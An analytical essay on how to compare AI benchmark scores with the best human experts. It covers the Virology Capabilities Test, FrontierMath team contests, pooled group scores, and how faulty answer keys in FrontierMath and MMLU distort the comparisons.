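The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, and specialists had an unusually good chance of scoring well in its human baseline. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Each had done at least a year of graduate-level research, and the average was nearly six years. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped those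 that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

For the baseline, each virologist answered a subset of items matched to their stated specialties. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) adds that the experts had not written or reviewed any of the items they answered. They averaged only 22.1% even with internet access, partly because they had to identify every correct statement in a list to earn the point. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, and it beat 94% of the experts when SecureBio compared it with each expert on the items that expert had answered.

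Newer models have raised the score further. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5, which outscored every expert. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. In June, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of about 54%, also higher than every expert's. The same month, Anthropic published slightly higher scores for two of its own models and compared them with the experts' average.

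| Candidate | VCT score | Experts outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert, on own specialties | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | all |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | all |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | |

SecureBio's announcement does not give the number of experts behind o3's 94% figure, but the reported percentages narrow it down. AI Frontiers reports that GPT-4o beat 53% of the experts, Gemini 1.5 Pro 67% and o1 89%, and it puts o3 at the 95th percentile rather than the 94th. The two smallest group sizes that could produce all these figures, along with those in the table, are 36 and 57. In a group of 36, two experts outscored o3 (34/36 is 94.4%). In a group of 57, three did (54/57 is 94.7%, which one source might have truncated to 94 and the other rounded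 to 95). Ties between experts and models could invalidate this inference, but it suggests that at most a handful of people did better than o3.

Even when only a few experts in a sample beat a model, many in the profession may be able to. If two of 36 randomly chosen virologists beat o3, the 95% interval for the share of all virologists who would do so runs from 0.7% to 19%. In a profession of 1,000, that is between 7 and 190 people. With three of 57, the interval is 1% to 15%. Beating 94% of a sample is strong evidence that a model is better than a typical specialist, but whether it is better than the best expert depends on the other 6% and on people who were never in the sample.

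GPT-5.5 and its successors beat everyone in the sample, which is better evidence, but untested experts could still score higher. When none of m people beats a model, we can be 95% confident that the share of the profession who would beat it is below 1 − 0.05^(1/m), or roughly 3/m. That limit is 8% for a sample of 36 and 5% for a sample of 57, so out of 1,000 virologists, as many as 80 in the first case and 50 in the second could still outscore GPT-5.6 Sol. The chance that the sample included the best of the 1,000 is only about 4% with 36 people and 6% with 57.

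These percentages are observed scores, and the fewer items each expert answered, the more luck could affect them. SecureBio's announcement doesn't give this number either. If each person answered 20 items, the standard error at the average score would be about 9 points. In a group of 36 virologists who all had a true score of 22.1%, there would then be about an even chance that at least one scored 45% or more, roughly o3's level. So the two or three people who beat o3 may have been exceptional virologists or ordinary ones who got lucky.

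The missing number also affects the estimate of the ceiling. We can roughly estimate how widely the experts' scores varied from the published percentiles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 11.5 points above the average expert and beat 75% of the experts. On a bell curve, the 75th percentile lies 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, which implies a standard deviation of about 17 points. The same calculation gives 18 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14 for o3. Using 16 as a compromise, we can subtract the variation due to luck and estimate the highest true score among 1,000 virologists, each tested on their own specialties.

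| Items per expert (assumed) | Standard error | Standard deviation of true scores | Projected best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 points | 9 points | 52% |
| 20 | 9 points | 13 points | 64% |
| 50 | 6 points | 15 points | 70% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's 54% is above the first projection and well below the other two. The published results are therefore compatible both with a model that outscores every living virologist and with one that scores 10 or 15 points below the best of them. If the observed standard deviation was 14 points instead of 16, the projections fall to 38%, 56% and 63%.

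These projections are crude. They assume that a model does about as well on the experts' subsets as on the whole test. They also use a bell curve, which fits badly because a mean of 22% and a standard deviation of 16 points would put some experts below zero. Scores clustered near zero often have a long upper tail. If these scores do, the best virologists would score higher than the table suggests. SecureBio could remove much of the doubt by publishing each expert's score and number of items.

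The AI's score is much less uncertain than the best human's. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at least ten times and reports a margin of error of only 0.3 points, which seems to cover the variation between runs but not the choice of items. Treating the 322 items as a sample from a larger pool gives a standard error of 2.8 points, which is still small compared with the uncertainty about the best human.

It is also unclear whether the best virologist would have to answer the whole test or only a personal subset, as the specialists did. The models had to answer all 322 items, and no virologist is likely to do equally well on all of them. On the whole test, the best individual might well score below the projections in the table, and the models' lead over any one person would then be more secure. SecureBio suggests that models do well because they have absorbed the consensus of many specialists, which an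 individual often fails to reproduce. A group may therefore be a fairer comparison, and Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* describes a $37,000 grant of March 2025 for a study of how experts perform on the VCT when they work together.

### Results from other biology tests

The VCT is one of several biology exams on which models have outscored the average expert. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology exams. The exams covered molecular biology, genetics, cloning, virology and biosecurity, and each model took every exam ten times. Over that period, the top score on the text-only part of the VCT more than quadrupled, and o3 scored twice as high as the expert virologists. Several models also matched or exceeded expert level on a set of cloning problems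 and on the biology questions in GPQA and in WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction.

Asking models to reason step by step before answering made little difference compared with simply asking the question, though Justen had expected it to help. The built-in extended reasoning of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually did raise scores. On three of the exams, the models' scores levelled off well below 100%, and Justen suspects that errors in the exams are the reason.

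The study is broad enough that the VCT result is unlikely to be a fluke of one exam, but it is weaker evidence of how good the best experts are. Running each model ten times makes the AI scores more precise, but not the human baselines. The top model's score also includes some luck because it is the highest of 27, though far less than the top score among a few people who each answered a few dozen items.

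The lead over experts also varied widely between exams. In April 2025, when o3 had double the experts' average on the VCT, AI Frontiers reported that it scored 78% on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, where experts averaged 79%. On BioLP-bench, a harder test of the same kind, o4-mini scored 34% and the experts 38%. A model that barely matched the average expert on one exam had presumably not overtaken the best experts in the same broad field, whatever it scored on another.

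Anthropic uses the top human score as a threshold in one of its tests. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has given a task on RNA sequences to 57 people since 2018, recruiting from what Anthropic calls the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Participants get a small set of sequences with measured scores, and must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. People had two to three hours and models had two. The model's average score over eight attempts must exceed the 75th percentile of participants to pass Anthropic's first threshold, and the top participant's score to pass the second.

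Comparing the model's average with the top participant's score is sound because a single lucky run can't decide the result. The test is also demanding, since the top human score probably includes some luck. Claude Mythos 5 passed the first threshold on both the prediction and the design task, and one of its attempts beat the best human design. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that one attempt by Claude Mythos 5.1 had beaten the top participant at prediction. Anthropic concluded from results like these that the models match the top performers in the US job market.

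The single winning attempts are weaker evidence than they seem. If a model's 8 attempts and the 57 participants' results all came from the same pool, the chance that the model had the highest result would be 8 in 65, or about 12%. With several models and several measures, one or two such wins would not be surprising. The models' averages, which beat at least three quarters of a strong group of participants, are better evidence, but they leave open whether the best of those 57 people would beat the models if both were tested again.

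## Should the pooled answers of many experts count as the human ceiling?

When an exam covers more fields than anyone can master, the fair human comparison for an AI may have to be a group. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's exam of about 300 original mathematics problems, ranges from number theory to differential geometry, and no mathematician knows the frontier of every field it covers. A group's score depends heavily on how the exam maker combines its members' answers.

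### Eight teams and one model

In *FrontierMath competition*, Epoch AI invited mathematicians to compete on 30 March 2025 for $10,000 in prizes. About forty people took part at MIT. Some were undergraduates with strong competition records, and others were subject experts, who had a graduate degree in their field or were working towards a PhD. Epoch AI split them into eight teams of four or five and gave each team 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems. The teams could search the internet and write code, but they could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150 each.

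Epoch AI wanted to test reasoning more than breadth of knowledge, so it chose problems to suit the participants. Seven were general problems that a strong undergraduate could follow, and the other sixteen were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Teams earned one point for each general problem and two for each advanced one, plus a bonus point for each of the five categories (general and the four advanced subjects) in which they solved at least one problem. The published scores count problems solved, which is not exactly what the teams were trying to maximize.

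| Candidate | Share solved | Problems out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 4.4 |
| o4-mini-medium | 22% | 5 |
| Top of the teams' usual range | 26% | 6 |
| All eight teams, pooled | 35% | 8 |

OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the leading model on FrontierMath, solved five of the 23 problems, beating the average team by less than one problem. With so few problems, its score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. It solved no problem that all eight teams had missed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems.

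None of the teams had experts in all four advanced fields, and most had about as many undergraduates as experts, so the average score probably understates what a well-chosen team could do. The pooled score fixes this by counting a problem as solved if any team solved it, so one team with the right specialist is enough. But pooling also gives the humans many attempts at each problem, which Epoch AI's analysis calls "multiple shots on goal". The analysis estimated human performance on these problems at 20–30%, between the average and pooled scores.

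### From 23 problems to the whole exam

The contest had a larger share of research-level problems than FrontierMath as a whole. Epoch AI corrected for this by weighting the success rate at each difficulty level by that level's share of the full exam.

| Level | Contest problems | Share of contest | Share of full exam | Weight of one contest problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (undergraduate) | 4 | 17% | 20% | 5 points |
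| Tier 2 (graduate) | 3 | 13% | 40% | 13 points |
| Tier 3 (research) | 16 | 70% | 40% | 2.5 points |

Reweighting raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30% and the pooled score from 35% to 52%. These two figures give the "30–50%" range that the analysis offers as the most informative human baseline for FrontierMath.

The analysis gives a reason to doubt its own method. The same weights would give o4-mini-medium about 37%, but the model scored 19% on the full exam. One possible explanation given there is that the easier contest problems were easy even for their tiers. The small number of problems is another weakness. Three Tier 2 problems carry 40% of the weight, so each moves the score by about 13 points. The model's five solutions give 37% only if one was in Tier 1, two in Tier 2 and two in Tier 3. If it had missed one more Tier 2 problem, its reweighted score would have been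 23%.

The 30–50% range is therefore a poor standard for judging AI scores on the full exam. Comparing it with the model's 19% suggests that people were far ahead, but the model did slightly better than the average team on the same problems. If the reweighting inflated the human scores in the same proportion as the model's, correcting for it would lower the range to about 15–27%. The raw contest scores are better evidence, but they apply only to these 23 problems and this time limit. They also predate the corrections to 42% of the exam's problems that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced in June 2026.

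### Five ways to combine experts

A hypothetical exam shows how much the choice of rule matters. It has equal numbers of physics, chemistry and biology items, and one specialist from each field takes it. Each specialist answers 80% of the items correctly in their own field and 40% in each of the other two. On any given item, whether one specialist answers correctly does not depend on whether the others do.

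| Rule | Human score |
|---|---|
| Average of the three | 53% |
| Best individual | 53% |
| Majority vote (at least two give the right answer) | 54% |
| Each item goes to its specialist | 80% |
| Any correct answer counts (pooled score) | 93% |

An AI that scored 70% would beat the majority vote by 16 points and trail the pooled score by 23. Voting barely helps this group because two of the three voters are always outside their field, so a specialist's correct answer often gets no second vote. Sending each question to its specialist works much better, and a real team could do it, since a question's field is usually obvious before anyone knows the answer. The pooled score is another 13 points higher because outsiders are sometimes right when the specialist is wrong, but to gain those points the team would need to know when to overrule its specialist.

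Even in their own field, specialists can be only slightly more accurate than individual non-specialists and much less accurate than a group of them. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, analysed 1,572 teaching cases that doctors and medical students had diagnosed online. An answer counted as correct if any of a person's top three diagnoses matched the case author's. Specialists got 66.3% of cases in their own specialty right, compared with 63.9% for other users and 85.5% for a combined list from nine non-specialists. On that exam, an AI that beat the matching specialist could still be far behind a group of non-specialists.

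### Equal numbers of attempts

The pooled score gives a group as many attempts as it has members. Psychologists recognised this effect decades ago. Hoppe (1962), in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, tested a model by Lorge and Solomon in which groups solve more problems than individuals simply because they have more members. If each person fails with probability F, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of m people succeeds is

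1 − F^m

On an exam with four options per question, someone who guesses at random gets about 75% of the questions wrong. If ten people guessed this way, at least one of them would be right on about 94% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁰), and that would be their pooled score. A pooled score is therefore almost meaningless on a multiple-choice exam such as GPQA. FrontierMath does not have this problem, because its answers are typically large integers or complicated exact expressions that are almost impossible to guess.

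Extra attempts raise a score even when nobody guesses. In the three-specialist example, the AI scored 70% and the pooled specialists scored 93%. If the AI also had three independent attempts at each item, it would solve 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, and beat the pooled score. In the FrontierMath contest, the pooled human score came from eight teams' submissions, while o4-mini-medium had one attempt. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer should justify such a comparison.

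Real attempts are far from independent. If each of the eight teams had had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, their pooled score would have been about 81%. It was 35% because the teams tended to solve the same problems. AI models' attempts aren't independent either. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 was run through the 290 private problems of Tiers 1–3 32 times, and ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI model that can also search the web, 16 times.

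| Runs | GPT-5: solved at least once | ChatGPT Agent: solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | |

GPT-5 solved 85 problems in its first run and another 49 over 31 more runs, but each doubling of the number of runs added fewer new problems than the one before. Epoch AI extrapolated this trend and expected GPT-5 to level off below 50%. As a check, it randomly picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but GPT-5 solved none of them. That limit applied only to the models available at the time. Less than a year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the harder Tier 4.

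In these runs, going from one attempt to eight multiplied the number of problems solved by about 1.4 for GPT-5 and 1.6 for ChatGPT Agent. With a similar gain from eight attempts, o4-mini-medium would have solved seven or eight contest problems instead of five. The pooled teams solved eight, so the humans' 13-point lead could be due mostly or entirely to their extra attempts. This estimate is crude because it uses gains from other models on a different mix of problems. But o4-mini showed a similar gain on the full exam, solving 33% of the problems at least once in 20 runs, compared with 19% in a single run of the medium version.

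Eight teams also differ from one another more than eight runs of one model do, so a pool of different models might be a fairer comparison. Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of many models and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once, 11 percentage points more than GPT-5 solved alone. When Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, mainly by model, 140 of the 165 solved problems were solved by at least two groups. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other group solved, the most of any group, probably because it was the only model with web search.

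The human group and the model need to submit the same number of answers for marking. Five mathematicians who discuss a dozen ideas and hand in one answer have made one attempt, and so has a model that generates many candidate solutions and chooses one to submit.

In a forecasting tournament in early 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten AI bots on 99 questions. It combined each team's forecasts by the same rule, taking the median on yes-or-no questions. The bots' combined forecasts scored 1.25 points worse, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval from 4.87 points worse to 2.37 points better). In the individual ranking, however, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. Which side appears to be ahead can therefore depend on whether individuals or groups are compared. The bots' combined forecast also got worse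 as Metaculus expanded their team from ten to fifty, because the additional bots were weaker.

The human score on ForecastBench, another forecasting exam, is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that this was unfair to a single AI model, because a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. The objection is weaker for the exam's current leader, which itself combines several models, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

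### Can a group find the right answer in the pool?

The best argument for the pooled score is that it measures what a profession can do. If one mathematician can solve a problem, the problem is within human reach, even if thousands of others fail. Exam makers use this reasoning to show that their tasks are solvable. ARC is a set of puzzles in which people infer a rule from coloured grids. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested crowd workers on ARC's 400 evaluation puzzles, with about ten people per puzzle. On the first attempt, the average success rate was 47.8%, but 95.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. The human score from the same answers therefore depends heavily on whether they are averaged or pooled.

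Some exam makers guard against flukes by requiring that at least two people solve each task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every task in ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, was solved by at least two people. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that only 62% of attempts succeeded in the exam's trials, which included many tasks that its makers later dropped. Such an exam can accurately be called "solvable by humans" even if no one person would score 100%.

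The pooled score is also useful as a deliberately hard test for AI. If a model beats it in one attempt, despite the group having had more, that is strong evidence that the model is better than any member. A lower score is much weaker evidence of how the model compares with individual members. Even a pooled score can be below the ceiling for the profession. Epoch AI recruited mostly from Boston's mathematicians, few of whom specialise in analysis, and a ninth team might have solved a problem that the other eight did not.

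The main objection is that a group taking the exam would have to pick out the right answers without the answer key. Its ability to do so depends on the problem's demonstrability, psychologists' term for how easily people who failed to solve a problem recognise a correct solution. As *The more the merrier?* explains, a group tends to settle on the right answer to a highly demonstrable problem as long as one member finds it. A short proof may convince everyone, but a virologist's hunch about why an experiment failed may not. Even in mathematics, a team with minutes left may be unable to check a long argument in a field that only one member knows.

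The same difficulty applies to AI models. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) contrasts coverage (pass@k) with selection, the share of problems for which the model returns the correct answer. Coverage is useful only with a reliable way to verify answers, such as a program that checks proofs. Without one, neither eight teams nor eight model runs could turn their pooled score into an actual exam result.

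The medical cases show how much accuracy can fall when a group's combined list is narrowed to one answer. Barnett and colleagues found that groups of nine were right on 85.6% of cases when any of the top three diagnoses on the list counted, but on 70.3% when only the top one did. Groups still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points when each person and each group gave one diagnosis, so much of the benefit of a group did not come from having more attempts.

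A group's majority vote can be more accurate than its best member. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, used 101 radiologists' readings of 182 mammograms to simulate groups of up to 15. On average, the majority's decisions were more accurate than those of the best radiologist in the group, and groups of nine achieved most of the gain. The radiologists worked independently, so they could not sway one another. For an exam on which voting works this well, the best individual's score is too low a benchmark for what people can achieve together.

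### When experts share the same errors

Voting improves on individuals only if most voters are more often right than wrong and they do not all make the same mistakes. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) describes a test in which neither condition held. Fifteen practitioners looked at 50 pairs of web page versions and predicted which version in each pair had done better in an A/B test, an experiment that shows each version to different visitors. All of them had at least two years' experience running such tests. Versions A and B had each won half the pairs, so guessing would score 50%.

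The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 pairs. Even their most confident answers were right only 49.3% of the time. Yet they agreed with each other far more than chance would predict, presumably because they had learned the same rules of thumb about web design.

A standard formula shows how little such a vote adds. If the correlation between any two people's answers is ρ, then m people carry about as much information as

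m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Dooskin estimated ρ at 0.54, which makes the fifteen experts worth about 1.8 independent judges. Adding hundreds more with the same habits would never bring the figure above 1/0.54, or about 1.9. The pooled score would hide this completely: fifteen people tossing coins would almost certainly include at least one correct answer for every pair, for a score of 100%.

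The study has clear weaknesses as evidence about experts. It is a company's research on its own product, an AI system that predicts A/B tests, and a low human score makes that product look better. The paper acknowledges this conflict of interest. Fifty pairs are also too few to rule out modest skill. The task may be nearly impossible too, since a screenshot may not contain enough information to predict how thousands of visitors will behave. Virologists and mathematicians answer questions with findable answers, so their votes should do better. But people trained on the same textbooks can still share a mistaken belief, and adding more of them to the vote would only make the group more consistently wrong.

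The AI system had the same weakness. Dooskin ran panels of 16 votes from a single model and found each panel was worth only about two independent votes. Replacing half of a panel's votes with votes from a different model barely changed the panel's accuracy.

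## What happens to the comparison when the answer key is wrong?

If the experts who write an exam share a mistaken belief, they can outvote a colleague who knows better and put the mistake into the answer key. A candidate who gives the right answer then loses the point. A faulty key can hide an AI system's real lead over the best experts or create a false one. It also limits the score any candidate, human or AI, can reach honestly.

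### A formula for faulty items

Let e be the share of faulty items on an exam, a the candidate's accuracy on the sound items, and m the share of faulty items on which the candidate's answer matches the key. Then

score = (1 − e)a + em

Suppose the key has a wrong answer for 8% of the items. A candidate who answers every item correctly would score 92%, the highest score attainable with only correct answers. To score 95%, even a candidate with a perfect record on the other items would have to match the key's wrong answer on three of every eight faulty ones.

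Such a score is a warning sign. The model may have seen the answers in training, or it may have learned the same mistakes from the sources that the exam's writers used. A harmless explanation is that fewer items are faulty than people thought. If an auditor finds 8 faulty items in a random sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 4% to 15%, so the attainable maximum could be anywhere from about 85% to 96%.

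Some faults lower a perfect candidate's score less than a wrong key does. If two options are equally correct and the key accepts only one, the candidate will match it about half the time. If none of four options is correct, a blind guess still matches the key a quarter of the time. On an exam where 4% of items have wrong keys and another 4% have two correct options, a perfect candidate would score about 94%.

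The formula also gives the difference between two candidates' scores:

difference = (1 − e)(a₁ − a₂) + e(m₁ − m₂)

The first term makes a real lead look slightly smaller, and the second can reverse it. Suppose 8% of the items have wrong keys. An expert answers 95% of the other items correctly and matches 10% of the wrong keys, while an AI answers 92% of the other items correctly and matches 60% of the wrong keys. The AI scores 89.4% and the expert 88.2%, because the AI matches more of the wrong keys.

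A very high score limits how many questions could have wrong answers in the key. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, so it lost at most 3.7% of the items, or about 7 of the 198, to errors in the key. The exam could contain more faulty items only if Astra gave the same wrong answers as the key on the others.

Adversarial filtering, in which an exam's makers keep only the questions that current models miss, raises the share of questions with wrong keys. Suppose 5% of the draft questions have wrong keys, and the models answer 60% of the sound questions correctly but match only 5% of the wrong keys. After filtering, 11% of the remaining questions have wrong keys. If the models answer 90% of the sound questions correctly, the share rises to 33%. The makers therefore need to check the remaining questions more closely when they filter with better models. Humanity's Last Exam also has this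 problem.

### FrontierMath: errors in 42% of problems

Mathematicians peer-reviewed every FrontierMath problem, and second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20. Epoch AI considered this comparable to the error rate of other major benchmarks, but the true rate was far higher. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked one by one.

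In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. On 12 June, it released version 2 of the exam and put the share with errors at 42%.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

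If the early reviewers and the later auditors counted the same kinds of error, the early reviewers missed about seven of every eight faulty problems. Errors are easy to miss because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Reading the official solution and finding it plausible is a much weaker check than solving the problem independently.

Using AI to find the errors may have introduced a bias. A model is most likely to flag a problem when its own answer differs from the key, and unlikely to flag one where it makes the same mistake as the problem's author. Mathematicians confirmed the corrections, but the errors that remain may disproportionately be ones that lower people's scores without lowering those of AI systems.

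FrontierMath answers are almost impossible to guess, so m should be close to zero for every candidate. The errors then lower all scores by about the same proportion, and correcting them should raise the scores but leave the rankings mostly unchanged. A model trained on the faulty solutions would be an exception. This is a concern because OpenAI funded the exam and has access to most of the problems and many of the solutions.

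Epoch AI withholds some material from OpenAI, so it can check for signs of memorization. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, on version 1 of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch AI did not find either difference statistically significant, and memorization would not easily explain why they go in opposite directions.

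GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3. If every error in version 1 made a correct answer count as wrong, the highest possible score on those tiers was 57%, and the model may have solved as many as 87% of the problems without errors. The 87% is an upper limit because some of the errors may not have changed the final answer.

The audit also casts doubt on an older estimate of what AI could do. In 2025, when models had collectively solved 57% of the Tier 1–3 problems, Epoch AI concluded that less than 70% were within their reach. The share of these problems without errors also turned out to be 57%. The match may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that the models were running out of problems with correct keys. Some of the problems that GPT-5 repeatedly failed may have had keyed answers that correct reasoning could not reach.

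Scores on the corrected Tier 4 are much higher than the roughly 5% the leading model achieved when Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025.

| Model | Tier 4, version 2 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

These figures are from henry. Astra's comes from OpenAI, which rounds it to 98% in its announcement. It corresponds to 40 correct answers on the 41 Tier 4 problems that remain private. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, so AI systems have now solved each of these problems at least once, and Epoch AI considers the tier saturated.

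Nobody has measured the best mathematician's score on Tier 4, but that matters less than usual here. The highest attainable score is at most 41 out of 41, so even the best mathematician or group of mathematicians could beat Astra's result by only one problem. The exam is too easy to show whether Astra or the best humans are better, but it can rule out a large human lead on these problems.

A model can reach the correct final answer without a complete solution. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, models had solved only three of its problems, and they did so by making correct assumptions without fully justifying them. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's approach was close to Pantone's own.

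The 2025 human results come from 23 uncorrected problems. If those had errors at the same rate as the rest, about ten were faulty, plausibly between 5 and 14. The eight problems the teams collectively solved would then be about 60% of the valid problems instead of 35%, and the average team's share would be about a third instead of 19%. Epoch AI's version 2 page does not give corrected human scores.

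Comparing the teams' published scores with a model's score on version 2 would therefore be unfair. The comparison with o4-mini-medium on the same 23 problems is fairer because the teams and the model were graded with the same key. Even there, faulty problems may have hurt the people more, since a team that spent an hour on one had less time for the others. Epoch AI could remove some of the doubt by regrading the teams' answers to problems where only the key changed.

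### Errors in MMLU

MMLU, the exam of 57 school and professional subjects, had similar problems years earlier. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject and estimated that 6.49% of the exam was faulty. They found faults in 57% of the virology questions. For example, one answer key listed sending in army teams from the EU and the US as the best way to prevent future outbreaks of Ebola.

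About a third of the virology questions had a wrong answer in the key, and another quarter had other faults, such as unclear wording. A perfect virologist would therefore have scored between 43% and 67%. An AI that scored 65% could have been close to perfect or merely good at matching a faulty key.

These errors also affect the comparison with MMLU's expert figure of 89.8%, which is an estimate based on real examinations. Many of MMLU's faults arose when its makers copied questions from their sources, for instance by dropping the correct option when they cut five options to four. Candidates in the real examinations never saw those faults. With 6.49% of questions faulty, people who would score 89.8% on a sound version would score only about 84–86% on MMLU itself. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 92.3%, which would put it 6 to 8 points ahead of these experts instead of 2.5.

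Gema and colleagues also looked for high values of m. In most of the seven worst subjects, models did worse on faulty questions than on sound ones, as expected. In professional law and formal logic, they sometimes did as well or better, which may mean that they had memorized the answers. The evidence of memorization is stronger in formal logic, where many keys are simply wrong. In law, many faulty questions don't say which country's law applies, and a model that answers according to American law will match the key without having memorized it.

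Removing the faulty questions changed some rankings sharply. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first. But only 43 sound questions remained, so a score of 90% would have a standard error of nearly 5 points, and some of that rise may be luck.

Another reported change cannot be right. GPT-4's score in human sexuality supposedly fell from 91% on all questions to 43% on the questions without errors. By the formula above, that would require at least 84% of the questions to be faulty, even if GPT-4 gave the keyed answer to every faulty question, but no subject had an error rate above 57%.

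### Finding faulty items from the pattern of answers

Checking thousands of questions by hand is expensive. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use the pattern of models' answers to decide which ones experts should check first. They start from the usual practice of summing up a model's ability in one overall score. If that score really contains everything the exam reveals about ability, then the probability that a candidate of ability θ answers item j correctly must have the form

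1/(1 + exp(zⱼ − θ))

where zⱼ is the item's difficulty. This is the Rasch model, which test designers have long used for human exams. Under it, a more able candidate is more likely to succeed on every item, so results on any two items should correlate positively.

A wrong key can make stronger models score worse on an item than weaker ones, because the strongest models give the true answer and lose the point, while some of the weaker ones match the key by mistake. The item's correlation with the rest of the exam then falls and may become negative. Truong and colleagues ranked the items in each of nine benchmarks by their average correlation with the other items, and experts examined the 50 lowest-ranked in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults.

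On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, the method led a reviewer to 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision had missed. Some faults were outside the answer key. The marking program accepted "$7" for one question but rejected "$7.00". In a Thai exam, software that read scanned pages had misread a seven as a three, which removed the correct option. Faults like these can change rankings substantially. After the earlier revision of GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second.

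The 84% measures how often a warning was justified, not how many faults the method missed. The method also needs results from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations. It can also flag a sound question that requires an unusual skill the strongest models lack.

For comparisons with the best experts, the method works worst on the items where it would be most useful. If every model misses an item, there is no correlation to measure, so a wrong key looks the same as a very hard question. If one brilliant candidate answers correctly and everyone else gives the key's wrong answer, the pattern looks almost normal. The faulty FrontierMath problems whose listed answers no model had matched were of the first kind, and finding them took people or models able to work out the correct answer.

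### When experts' judgements are the key

A mathematician can prove that a FrontierMath answer key is wrong. Other exams can't be checked this way, because their keys are what most experts or annotators said. A model more accurate than those people would lose a point whenever it was right and they were wrong.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) showed in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that it is sometimes possible to prove that a model beats the average annotator without knowing any of the true answers. The proof sets an upper limit on the annotators' accuracy and a lower limit on the model's.

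The upper limit comes from how often people agree. Let aᵢ be the probability that person i gives the true answer. Two people who are both right must agree, so

P(i and j agree) ≥ P(both right) ≥ aᵢaⱼ

The second step assumes that one person's being right does not make the other less likely to be right. Averaging over all pairs, with each person also paired with themselves, gives

average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

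People always agree with themselves, so including each person's pairing with themselves makes the limit too loose when the group is small. Leaving these pairings out gives a tighter limit, which in theory is exact if everyone is equally accurate and approximate otherwise.

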